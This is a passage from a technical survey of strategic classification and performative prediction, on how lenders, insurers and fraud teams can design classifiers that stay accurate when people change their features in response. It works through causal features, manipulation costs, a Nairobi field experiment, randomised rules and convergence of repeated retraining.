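$R_M(h)$ is the share of people the classifier $h$ would misclassify if everyone changed only manipulable features and outcomes stayed the same. $R_I(h)$ is the share who would not get a positive decision by changing only improvable features. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the objective only guards against manipulation, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the classifier approves everyone.

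Real applicants mix different types of change. Suppose a score is the sum of one improvable and one manipulable feature, the effort a change takes is its straight-line distance, and passing is worth 2 units of effort. An applicant who is 2.5 points short would not try to close the gap by improvement alone, because that would take 2.5 units. Instead, she raises both features by 1.25, which takes about 1.77 units, so half of the increase in her score is gaming. But she also improves by 1.25, which she would not have done if only improvement could close the gap. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, if passing by improvement alone is worth the effort for an applicant, passing is also worth the effort when she is free to change everything. The reverse is false whenever a manipulable feature has any weight.

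They report that their classifiers matched the accuracy of existing methods on simulated and real datasets and led to more improvement and less manipulation. In their cost model, changing an improvable feature never makes a manipulable one easier or harder to change, which excludes the portfolio example above.

### Two shifts in the data

Horowitz and Rosenfeld prioritize accuracy in *Causal Strategic Classification*. They argue that any change in outcomes, for better or worse, may cause a predictor to make errors. They distinguish two ways in which people's responses to the model alter the data.

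When people change a non-causal feature, they keep their old outcome. The outcome rate at any feature value then becomes the average of the old rates of the groups now at that value, weighted by their size. In the car colour example, the grey group's new claim rate of 7.3% is the weighted average of 6% for the original 50 drivers and 10% for the 25 who switched. An insurer that could predict who would switch could have calculated this rate from its old records, but it could not recover the lost information about which grey-car drivers used to drive red cars.

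When people change a feature that causes the outcome, the outcome changes too. Their response to the model is then a covariate shift if the hidden causes are independent of the recorded ones. They were not independent in the steady-job example. Even under a covariate shift, the decision-maker needs new outcome data for feature values that were rare in the old data.

To handle both changes together, Horowitz and Rosenfeld minimise

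$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x^f) \neq h^*(x_c^f, u)\}\big].$$

Here $x^f$ stands for a person's features after she responds to $f$, $x_c^f$ for the causal features among them, $u$ for the hidden causes of her outcome, and $h^*$ for the true rule that produces outcomes. The usual objective in strategic classification uses her old outcome $y$ instead of $h^*(x_c^f, u)$.

Because the decision-maker knows neither $h^*$ nor $u$, Horowitz and Rosenfeld train a second model to predict outcomes from all the recorded features. They feed it the new values of the causal features and the old values of the others, because the old values still contain information about $u$. After deployment the records contain only the altered values, so the method estimates the originals from the distribution of features in the old data and the assumed costs. An optional term favours classifiers that lead people to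 rarely seen feature values, so that later rounds of training can learn from them.

They tested the method over ten rounds of retraining on two datasets, one of card transactions and one of spammers on a social network. The table gives results for the best model from each method. Net improvement is the share of outcomes that turned positive minus the share that turned negative. Welfare is the value of the decision to a person minus the person's cost of changing features, averaged over everyone.

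| Training method | Card fraud: accuracy | Card fraud: net improvement | Card fraud: welfare | Spam: accuracy | Spam: net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on old data | 66.7% | 0.3% | 0.25 | 75.4% | 0.4% |
| ERM repeated each round | 75.8% | 0.5% | −0.06 | 77.2% | −2.1% |
| Anticipates changed features only | 78.4% | 0.8% | −0.16 | 84.0% | −7.2% |
| Anticipates changed features and outcomes | 86.6% | 10.2% | −0.48 | 92.4% | 2.4% |
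| The same, with the optional term | 87.8% | 12.2% | −0.65 | 92.7% | 3.1% |

In the spam experiment, one of the true causes improves the outcome up to a point and worsens it beyond that. This turning point lies outside the range of most of the old data, and the method that ignored changes in outcomes encouraged people to go past it. As a result, 7.2% of users went from a positive outcome to a negative one, and the method's estimated accuracy was 91.2%, while its true accuracy was 84.0%. A decision-maker who knows that a feature is a cause can therefore still reward too much of it.

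These results are evidence about the algorithm but provide little evidence about fraudsters. The card data contained only 492 frauds, so the researchers generated more from a statistical model. They also chose which features to call causes and which to hide, took new labels from a neural network and simulated every response. "Improvement" on the card data means that changing a fraudulent transaction's features makes it legitimate, but most features in a real transaction log are effects of the fraud. In one useful check, the researchers assigned some features to the wrong type, and accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when they dropped those features.

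Accuracy and improvement rose together in the card experiment, but they don't always. Horowitz and Rosenfeld describe a case in which only half of the rejected group could become qualified by changing their features. If that group has 100 people and the approval bar is within reach, all of them will change their features to meet it, so 50 will become qualified and 50 will be wrongly approved. A lender that trains for accuracy will instead set the bar out of reach, because then it makes no errors, even though no one improves.

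In one small simulation, an ordinary classifier was 80% accurate when nobody responded to it and 54% accurate when people did. With the method that anticipates changed outcomes, people's responses made them easier to predict. Accuracy reached 89% because the method led people out of a region where good and bad outcomes were mixed and into one where nearly all were good.

### Moving people out of the ambiguous region

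Góis and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this effect can remove every error. In their graph, described earlier, the hidden variable $U$ influences both the outcome and the spurious feature $X_s$ but has no link to the causal feature $X_c$, so the complication from the steady-job example doesn't arise. For the theorem, they also assume that $X_c$ and $U$ fully determine the outcome.

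A value of $X_c$ is ambiguous if the outcome there could be good or bad depending on $U$. One of their examples has a single causal feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a $U$ that equals 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is good if

$$X_c + 0.5\,U \geq 0.$$

Everyone with $X_c \geq 0$ has a good outcome, and nobody with $X_c$ below −0.5 does. Between the two, only people with $U = 1$ do, and the lender cannot see $U$. If the lender approves applicants with $X_c \geq 0$ and nobody changes $X_c$ in response, it wrongly rejects 12.5% of applicants. Suppose instead that approval is worth $\delta = 0.5$ to each applicant and that raising $X_c$ by some amount costs the same amount, so applicants will raise it by up to 0.5 to be approved. Everyone between −0.5 and 0 then raises $X_c$ to 0, where the outcome is good whatever their $U$. The lender approves 75% of applicants, all of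 whom repay, and rejects the 25% who would not have repaid.

The theorem generalises this to several causal features. It assumes that raising the causal features (or lowering them, if less is better) never harms the outcome, and that this direction is the same for every $U$. It also assumes that the score behind the outcome changes continuously with these features, that a change of limited size can move anyone from the ambiguous region to a good outcome, and that the cost of a change is a standard measure of distance. Under these conditions, a classifier that uses only causal features can make no errors for every sufficiently large $\delta$. It does this by setting a standard that would be too strict for the population before people respond.

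The lender has to know where to put the bar, and in this example setting it slightly too low causes far more errors than setting it slightly too high. If the bar is at −0.01, applicants stop there, and those with $U = 0$ default. At $\delta = 0.5$ the error rate rises from zero to almost 13%. A bar at $+0.01$ wrongly rejects only 0.25% of applicants. A lender that is unsure of the boundary should therefore err on the strict side, at least if it cares only about its own errors.

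Causal features may not be the best choice when $\delta$ is smaller. At $\delta = 0.2$, the causal rule in the example has an error rate of 7.5%, compared with about 6.3% for the best linear rule that also uses $X_s$. Both have an error rate of about 4.2% at $\delta = 1/3$, and above that the causal rule is the best linear rule.

Góis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with one causal and one spurious feature. For each $\delta$, they searched a grid of linear classifiers for the one that made the fewest errors after applicants responded to it. The best weight on the spurious feature shrank as $\delta$ grew and eventually reached zero. They then trained classifiers for one value of $\delta$ and tested them at another. A larger $\delta$ in the test than in training corresponds to applicants who want the loan more than the lender expected. In that case, classifiers restricted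 to the causal feature remained optimal, while those that had been free to use the spurious feature did poorly.

A version that took only the distribution of the features from real data gave qualitatively similar results. Applicants' income was the causal feature and their age was the spurious one, and the simulated applicants could change their age.

### What a bounded loss guarantees

If chance also affects the outcome, no bar removes all the errors. For this case, Góis and colleagues consider a classifier $\hat f$ trained on old data and measure its cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happens. In bits, a model that predicts 50% for everyone always has a loss of exactly 1. They split the loss after the response into

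$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f^*)\big]}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[g \log\frac{f^*}{\hat f} + (1-g)\log\frac{1-f^*}{1-\hat f}\Big]}_{\text{transfer error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(g)\big]}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

All averages are over the data that results from using $\hat f$. The function $g(x_c, u)$ is the true probability of a good outcome, given the causes and the hidden variable. The function $f^*$ is the best predictor for the new data that uses the same features as $\hat f$. Missing information is the loss from not seeing $U$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures it as the extra loss from predicting $f^*$ when the truth is $g$. Transfer error is the extra loss from using $\hat f$ instead of $f^*$. Entropy is the randomness that would remain even if the lender could see everything.

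A classifier that uses only causal features has no transfer error if it was the best such predictor on the old data. This is because a change in $X_c$ is a covariate shift in the causal graph of Góis and colleagues, so the best predictor stays the same. They conclude that the classifier's loss is at most $H(U) + H(Y \mid X)$, the entropy of the hidden variable plus the entropy of the outcome given the features. They prove that no such bound exists for classifiers that also use spurious features.

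The bound on the causal classifier is weak. If $U$ is a fair coin flip, $H(U)$ alone is 1 bit, the same loss the lender gets by predicting 50% for everyone. The split gives a slightly better bound. Without transfer error, the other two terms add up to the uncertainty about $Y$ given $X_c$, which cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. The causal classifier is then only guaranteed to do no worse than a forecast that uses no information.

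The other classifiers have no bound because of cases like this one. A lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying reaches a threshold. Applicants who change their features in response stop exactly at the threshold, so the model's prediction for each of them equals the threshold. Suppose that only 60% of them repay, because many reached it by changing the spurious feature. Their transfer error is about 0.45 bits at a threshold of 90%, 1.7 bits at 99% and 3.0 bits at 99.9%, and it keeps growing as the threshold approaches 100%. A lender with a 90% threshold will never see the extreme values. If it counts wrong decisions instead of using cross-entropy, its loss cannot exceed 1, whatever features it uses.

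The classifier with the bounded loss therefore doesn't always have the lower loss. Góis and colleagues show this in simulations that vary how hard each feature is to change. When the spurious feature was much easier to change, the causal classifier did significantly better. When the causal feature was much easier to change, applicants left the spurious feature alone and it remained informative about $U$, so the classifier that used both features did slightly better. These results suggest that a lender that doesn't know how hard the features are to change risks less by leaving out the spurious one. A stable blanket would be an intermediate option, since it also uses effects of the outcome that actors cannot influence, but the graph in these simulations contains no effects of the outcome.

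### Costs and benefits for the people being scored

A lender that expects applicants to game their scores can protect itself by raising its cutoff. Suppose applicants who honestly score 600 or more repay, and anyone can add 50 points with a few easy tricks. The lender raises the cutoff to 650, and an applicant with an honest 620 must use the tricks too or lose the loan. According to Góis and colleagues, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that anticipating gaming in this way harms the people being scored when their features have no causal effect on the outcome.

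The card fraud results above suggest that people can end up worse off even when their outcomes change. As accuracy rose from 66.7% to 87.8% and more outcomes improved, average welfare fell from 0.25 to −0.65. But the welfare measure counts every approval as a benefit, even if the borrower later defaults.

Góis and colleagues reply to the pessimistic result by counting that later harm. A person can get a mortgage and lose the house, or get into a college and fail the courses. In their model an applicant gains $\delta$ from a positive decision, pays the cost of changing her features, and loses $\delta_2$ if the decision was positive and her outcome is bad. With $\delta_2 = 0$ they reach the same conclusion as Milli and colleagues, even though features can now affect outcomes: under their assumptions, a lender that anticipates responses approves fewer feature values, and applicants are worse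 off on average. With a larger $\delta_2$, applicants can gain from the stricter rule. The condition is

$$\delta_2 > \frac{C + \delta\,(P_{\text{lost good}} + P_{\text{lost bad}})}{P_{\text{improved}} + P_{\text{lost bad}}}.$$

The numerator is what applicants lose when the lender starts to anticipate their changes. $C$ is the average extra cost of changing features, $P_{\text{lost good}}$ is the share of applicants who would have been approved and repaid but now get no loan, and $P_{\text{lost bad}}$ is the share who would have been approved and defaulted but now get no loan. The denominator is the share of applicants who avoid a default, either because they now get no loan or because they now improve enough to repay one ($P_{\text{improved}}$).

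In the example with the ambiguous region and $\delta = 0.5$, the best linear rule for a lender that expects no responses uses both features. Once applicants respond, this lender approves 87% of them, and 16% of all applicants get a loan and default. A lender that anticipates responses uses a stricter rule, which approves 75% and leads to no defaults. Applicants' average utility is 0.3125 under the stricter rule and about $0.38 - 0.16\,\delta_2$ under the first, so on average they prefer the stricter rule once $\delta_2$ exceeds about 0.43. Approval is worth 0.5, so when $\delta_2$ is between about 0.43 and 0.5, they prefer the stricter rule on average even though a borrower who defaults is still slightly better off than if they had been turned down.

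The stricter rule leads more people to improve overall, with 75% able to repay instead of 71%, but it leaves about 6% of applicants worse off. Under the laxer rule, these applicants raise $X_c$ far enough to repay and get the loan. The stricter bar is out of their reach, so they no longer try. The simulations only show which values of $\delta_2$ would be enough, and its size for real borrowers would have to be measured.

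### Actors who change the outcome directly

In the models so far, people change their features, and the outcome changes as a result. A job applicant can also change the outcome itself by becoming more skilled, which raises her test score. Góis and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Somerstep, Sun and Ritov on actors who can change their outcome directly. It identifies conditions under which strategic classification benefits these actors in labour markets.

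A test score is an effect of skill, so an employer that avoided anticausal features would not use it. Suppose half of applicants are skilled, and 90% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled pass the test. Of those who pass, 82% are skilled. The employer starts hiring those who pass, and people respond by learning until 70% of applicants are skilled. If the test works as before, 91% of those who pass are now skilled. The old estimate of 82% is too low, but the employer can correct it without observing new outcomes, just as the fraud team could correct for a new fraud rate.

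The same reward could lead unskilled applicants to memorise the answers instead. If that raises their pass rate from 20% to 60% and nobody learns anything, only 60% of those who pass are skilled. Chen and colleagues likewise contrast improving one's coding with memorising the answers to coding problems, and they expect memorising to take less effort. An employer that wants applicants to improve rather than memorise would need a test that takes more effort to pass by memorising than by learning the skill.

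## How the cost of manipulation decides which features stay useful

A feature's place in the causal graph determines how changing it affects the outcome, but how many people change it depends on how difficult or expensive that is. Income is a cause of repayment, but an applicant can easily type a higher figure into a form. The age of an applicant's oldest credit account probably has little effect on repayment, yet lenders could rely on it as long as waiting was the only way to get an older account. Piggybacking, described earlier, made an old account easier to get without changing the causal graph.

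### A threshold and the price of crossing it

*Strategic Classification* treats the problem as a game. The decision-maker publishes a classifier $f$ that gives every set of features a value of $+1$ or $-1$. An actor with features $x$ then presents the features

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{z}\,\big[f(z) - c(x, z)\big],$$

where $c(x,z)$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $z$. The decision-maker's payoff is the share of people for whom $f(\Delta(x))$ matches the true label. That label depends on the original features, so every change in this model is gaming. Hardt and colleagues call the best payoff available after people respond the strategic maximum. For general costs it is NP-hard even to approximate, which means that no known algorithm does so efficiently.

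The problem becomes tractable if costs are separable, meaning that each set of features $z$ has a value $c(z)$ and moving there from $x$ costs $c(z) - c(x)$. Let approval be worth $v$, and let $k$ be the lowest value of $c(z)$ among the features that the rule approves. Approval is worth the cost of moving for everyone with $c(x) \geq k - v$, while for everyone else, moving to any approved features costs more than $v$. Any rule therefore sorts people by $c(x)$ alone, and the decision-maker only has to choose $k$. This means that a feature that costs nothing to change has no influence on who gets approved, even if it is highly predictive.

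Podimata lists another common form, in which the cost is a constant times the distance moved. Suppose 400 loan applicants have honest scores spread evenly from 0 to 4, and those with a score of 2 or more repay. Approval is worth 1 and each unit of change costs 2, so nobody moves by more than 0.5. With the threshold at 2, the 50 applicants between 1.5 and 2 raise their scores, get loans and default. If the lender raises the threshold to 2.5, those 50 can no longer reach it but everyone who would repay still can, so the lender makes no errors.

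Some creditworthy applicants now have to game the score too, as in the earlier example of a cutoff raised from 600 to 650. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) also describes this burden. For the 50 applicants between 2 and 2.5, gaming uses up half the value of the loan on average, and for someone at exactly 2, all of it.

The correction depends on the cost estimate. The next table shows what happens if the lender assumes a cost of 2 but the true cost differs.

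| True cost per unit | Furthest move | Threshold at 2 | Threshold at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 wrongly approved | 50 wrongly approved |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 wrongly approved | No errors |
| 4 | 0.25 | 25 wrongly approved | 25 wrongly refused |
| Prohibitive | 0 | No errors | 50 wrongly refused |

The higher threshold makes fewer errors as long as the assumed cost is more than half the true cost. A rough estimate of the cost is therefore better than none here, unless it makes the feature seem much easier to change than it is.

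People also differ in how easily they can change a feature. Suppose half of the applicants at every score can raise it by 0.5 and the other half cannot change it. With a threshold of 2, the lender wrongly approves 25 applicants who gamed their scores. With a threshold of 2.5, it wrongly refuses 25 creditworthy applicants who cannot game theirs. A threshold in between produces both kinds of error, still 25 in total. The score now reflects both creditworthiness and the ability to game it, and moving the threshold cannot separate the two.

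### Shrinking a feature's weight

A decision-maker that uses a score instead of a yes-or-no decision can reduce the weight on a feature without dropping it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) works out how far to reduce it. In its model, an actor's payoff is the score minus a cost that rises with the square of the change in the feature. With one feature and a weight of $\beta$, an actor changes the feature by $g\beta/c$, where $c$ is the feature's cost and $g$ is that person's gaming ability. If everyone had the same $g$, everyone would shift the feature by the same amount, and the decision-maker could correct for it by changing the intercept. Differences in $g$ add noise that changing the intercept can't remove.

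For a feature with variance 1 whose correct weight without gaming is 1, and a gaming ability that is unrelated to the outcome and has a mean and variance of 1, the smallest error beyond the unavoidable noise is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \frac{\beta^4}{c^2}.$$

The first term is the loss from giving the feature too little weight. The second is the noise from gaming. Halving the weight reduces this noise by a factor of 16, because people respond less to a smaller weight and the score depends less on what they do.

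| Cost $c$ | Best weight | Error with the best weight | Error if the rule ignores gaming | Error without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 200 | 1 |

At a manipulation cost of 1, ignoring gaming is worse than dropping the feature, and a weight of 0.59 is much better than either. Even the feature in the table that is easiest to manipulate should get a small weight. The calculation assumes that changing the value the decision-maker records doesn't change the outcome, but it doesn't depend on whether the feature causes the outcome. A cause that people misreport and an effect of the outcome should therefore be treated the same way if their manipulation costs are equal.

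Björkegren and colleagues use this reasoning to criticise the common practice of keeping only features thought to be stable. They call it a dogmatic prior because it assumes that every included feature is impossible to manipulate and that every excluded one can be manipulated at no cost. The criticism applies to invariance methods when an analyst uses them to decide which features to keep. It is weaker when a feature costs almost nothing to change, or when nobody has any idea of the costs.

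Gaming can also be informative. If the people who can easily change a feature are also the ones the decision-maker wants to select, a change in the feature is evidence in their favour, and the best weight can be larger than this formula gives.

### A field experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, and the researchers built an app that collected the same kind of data. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to a predicted personal characteristic, such as income or intelligence.

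In some weeks participants had no incentive to change anything, which showed their natural behaviour. In others the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, and their response revealed the cost of manipulating that behaviour. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain that they also held focus groups to find the most effective tricks and discussed ways to change behaviour with participants, since people would eventually find such tricks themselves.

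In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about \$10) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard rule or one that anticipated gaming, and either kept the rule secret or showed participants the formula and gave them a calculator. The standard rules came from LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors, and no rule used more than three behaviours. The table gives the rules for income. A cost of 0.48 means a reward of one cent per call would lead a typical participant to make about two extra calls a week.

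| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Standard weight (cents) | Weight anticipating gaming (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Making calls doesn't raise anyone's income, but changing the number of calls is about 14 times as costly as changing the number of texts sent. Changing the number of calls received is even more costly, at 1.11. The second rule cuts the weight on texts sent by 73% and the weight on calls by only 13%. People in the top tenth for gaming ability found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as those in the bottom tenth.

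Across all the characteristics, disclosing the standard rule raised its typical error from \$3.78 to \$4.64, or 23%. The rule that anticipated gaming had an error of \$4.13 when disclosed, 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. It avoided 59% of the increase in error from disclosure, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. For income alone, the gap between the two rules was not clear, as their errors under disclosure were \$3.68 and \$3.48, with standard errors of almost \$0.20 each.

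The experiment supports the claim that non-causal features can remain useful if they are costly to change, but the test was mild because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, leaving little accuracy to lose. The cost model also predicted an error of \$7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual \$4.64. People seem to respond less to a three-part formula they see for a week than to a payment for one behaviour, although borrowers with months to practise might respond as much as the model predicts.

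Secrecy worked well over the same short period. When participants didn't know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction it rewarded. But Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a scammer who studied one lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took \$30,000 in a day. Working out the rule can take most of the effort of gaming it, and each fraud after that takes little more.

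### When the costs are uncertain

Few decision-makers can pay people to manipulate their features for months, so Björkegren and colleagues tried cheaper ways to estimate the costs of manipulation. In the 2020 version of their paper, 177 people, from PhD holders to online workers, guessed how strongly Kenyans would respond to each incentive. Their guesses implied costs that were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

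The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) estimates manipulation costs from answers to hypothetical survey questions. The answers implied that changing calls cost only 1.4 times as much as changing texts, although the measured ratio was 14. For income, the cost model predicted an error of \$3.64 for a disclosed rule based on the survey, compared with \$3.59 for one based on measured costs and \$3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, the survey brought no gain. These results are predictions from the same cost model that overestimated the damage in the field.

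In one simulation in the 2020 paper, the rule had a squared error of 1.9 when it used the correct costs. The error rose to 10.8 when the estimated costs were double the true ones and ignored that some behaviours become easier to change together. Ordinary regression had an error of 3,961, but the researchers chose this example to show how badly standard methods can fail.

More powerful models do not remove the need for cost estimates. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFN, a model pretrained on many synthetic tables, became less accurate as more of its inputs were manipulated. The proposed remedy is to give the model examples with features altered as people would alter them, which still requires assuming a cost of manipulation. The manipulation in these tests was simulated.

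### Bounding the size of the shift

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the cost with a limit on how far the data may move. It uses a recorded variable, called an anchor, that shifts the data from outside, and the environment label can play this role. Write $r = Y - b^\top X$ for the error of a linear predictor and $\bar r_E$ for its average in environment $E$. The objective is

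$$\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r_E)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_E^{\,2}\big].$$

The first term measures errors within environments. The second is the penalty, which is large if the predictor is too high on average in some environments and too low in others. At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is the same as ERM. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the average error must be zero in every environment, which is a weaker form of invariance than ICP's. For values in between, and under a linear causal model, the objective equals the worst squared error over all shifts in the same directions as those in training and up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large.

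Suppose $Y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $X = Y + d + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise of variance 1 and the shift $d$ is $+1$ in one training environment and $-1$ in the other. The best weight on $X$ is then $1/(2+\gamma)$.

| Method | Weight on $X$ | Squared error at $d = \pm 1$ | Squared error at $d = \pm 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM ($\gamma = 1$) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
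| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 9$) | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Full invariance ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who expects shifts up to three times as large as before sets $\gamma$ to 9. The resulting predictor does better than the other two at $d = \pm 3$, but does worse than ERM if the shift stays at its old size.

Gaming fits this description only in part. The guarantee covers a uniform shift, as when everyone has the same gaming ability and earns the same reward per unit. When the reward comes from crossing a threshold, only the people just below it move, so the shift depends on each person's features and the guarantee no longer applies. The method also treats the size of the shift as given, although people shift a feature less when the model gives it less weight. More seriously, $\gamma$ magnifies only shifts that occurred in training. If the share of red cars was the same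 in all ten countries, and colour had the same relation to claims in each, the penalty on colour is zero for any $\gamma$, and the insurer gets no protection against drivers who switch to grey.

### Using what actors want

Adversarial training, a standard defence in machine learning, prepares a model for the most damaging change of a limited size, whatever its direction. In the example with 400 applicants and moves of up to 0.5, the most damaging response would have some creditworthy people lower their scores, so that the lender wrongly refuses them. With those cases included, every threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 has a worst case of 100 errors. Adversarial training therefore does not favour 2.5, even though that threshold makes no errors when applicants simply want loans.

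Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, argue that adversarial training is too cautious because it guards against opponents with any possible aim. Their alternative guards against every opponent in a set of plausible incentives. If the analyst can't rule out any aims, the method is the same as adversarial training, and the more aims the analyst can rule out, the more there is to gain. In their experiments, even mild knowledge of what opponents want helped, though how much depended on how those aims related to the prediction task. A lender can safely assume that applicants want approval, but a fraudster's aim in a single transaction is harder to identify, since he may send a small one only to see whether the bank blocks it.

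### Randomised decisions

A decision-maker can also reduce the reward for a small change. In the population where half of the applicants can move by 0.5 and half cannot, every threshold led to at least 25 errors. If the chance of approval instead rises linearly from 0 at a score of 1.75 to 1 at 2.25, adding 0.1 to a score raises the chance by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.2 and costs 0.2, so nobody gains by moving. The lender makes 12.5 errors on average, and no applicant spends anything on gaming. The lender still has to know the cost, because at a cost of 1 per unit applicants would again gain by moving.

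Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study the general case, in which the decision-maker publishes a set of classifiers with probabilities and draws a new one for each decision. The best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a randomised rule can put all its probability on one classifier. They also claim that it is strictly better if the best fixed classifier still makes errors and there are two equally good ones that actors cannot game in the same way. The proof assumes that the actors' best response to a classifier is also the worst response for the decision-maker, which isn't generally true. In the first example, the threshold of 2.5 makes no errors only because creditworthy applicants respond to it.

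Randomisation treats identical applicants differently. Björkegren and colleagues avoid it because it undermines a major aim of transparency, which is for people to know how the decision-maker evaluates them. If the lender makes a new random draw for every application, a refused applicant can also keep applying until she is accepted.

### Choosing a defence

A designer who suspects that people will change a feature can anticipate the response, drop the feature or limit the shift, and each choice fails in a different way. In the earlier one-feature model, a rule designed for a cost of 1 has an error of 0.29 if that estimate is right and 0.77 if the true cost is 0.5. Dropping the feature gives an error of 1, which is better only if the true cost is less than about 44% of the estimate. Below that point the rule's error grows quickly, to about 5 at a true cost of 0.2. If the feature is harder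 to change than expected, the rule does no worse than planned.

Dropping the feature loses a known amount of accuracy, equal to what the feature provided before anyone gamed it. The loss is small for a weak predictor and large in fraud detection, where a fraudster could change nearly every feature with enough effort. Limiting the shift makes sense if the designer can say how far a feature might move but not who will move it or why, and if past environments contain smaller shifts of the same kind.

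A lender can estimate what manipulation costs from surveys or small experiments, since most of its applicants are ordinary people with ordinary budgets, but a fraud team cannot survey fraudsters. It could hire testers to evade the model and record the time and money they need, but the testers' cheapest method gives only an upper limit on what a fraudster would have to spend.

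## Retraining and learning from the actors' responses

A decision-maker that cannot predict how people will respond to a model can deploy it, collect the new records and train again. This requires no causal graph or estimate of manipulation costs, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it as the usual way to deal with all kinds of shifting data. But the model may be wrong until the new records arrive, and its replacement may change people's behaviour again.

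### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues proposed a theory of this cycle in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights in a credit score, and $z = (x, y)$ for a record. The performative risk is the model's average loss on $D(\theta)$, the data that result from deploying it:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

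A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big],$$

which means that no other model does better on the records that this one brought about. A lender can check for stability by retraining on its latest records and seeing whether the model changes. It can't check for optimality this way, because those records do not generally show how another model would do after its own deployment.

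The two can differ, as the earlier example of interest rates and defaults shows. In one group of borrowers, the default rate was 15% plus a quarter of the predicted rate, because a higher prediction meant higher interest. Predicting 20% is stable, since 20% then default, and the average squared error is 0.16. If the lender predicts 5% instead, interest falls, 16.25% default, and the error is about 0.149. The prediction is now about 11 points too low, but the error is still smaller because rarer defaults are easier to predict. Retraining would never lead the lender to 5%, because on the records collected at 20%, predicting 5% has an error of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for predicting 20%.

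Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting current conditions, from steering, which means moving people to conditions where errors are smaller. Steering can harm the people it moves. For example, in a riskier group where the default rate is 60% plus a quarter of the predicted rate, the stable prediction is 80%. The optimal prediction is 95%, which raises the default rate from 80% to 84%. A lender that also cares about defaults has to include them in its loss function.

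*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that when predictions affect outcomes but not features, a decision-maker who may randomise can always find predictions that match the outcomes they produce. These predictions can still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if the chance of an outcome always equals the forecast, a forecast of 50% is stable but has an error of 0.25, the largest possible here. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are also stable, and have no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

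Finding the optimum requires trying models that look worse on current data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) that keeps these trials to a minimum. Each deployment provides whole records, on which the lender can score every other model. The method combines these records with a limit on how strongly people respond. Suppose the lender in the first group knows that raising its prediction by one point raises defaults by at most a quarter of a point. From the records collected at 20%, it can then rule out every prediction above 30% without trying any, but it cannot rule out 5%.

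### When repeated retraining settles down

Repeated retraining picks the best model for the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges under a condition on three constants:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move. If two models differ by a distance $d$, their distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the records to turn one distribution into the other.
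- The convexity constant $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change. With a large $\gamma$, the loss has a sharp minimum that is hard to move.
- The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, changes when a record changes by one unit.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and after $k$ rounds

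$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\text{PS}}\| \leq \Big(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{PS}}\|.$$

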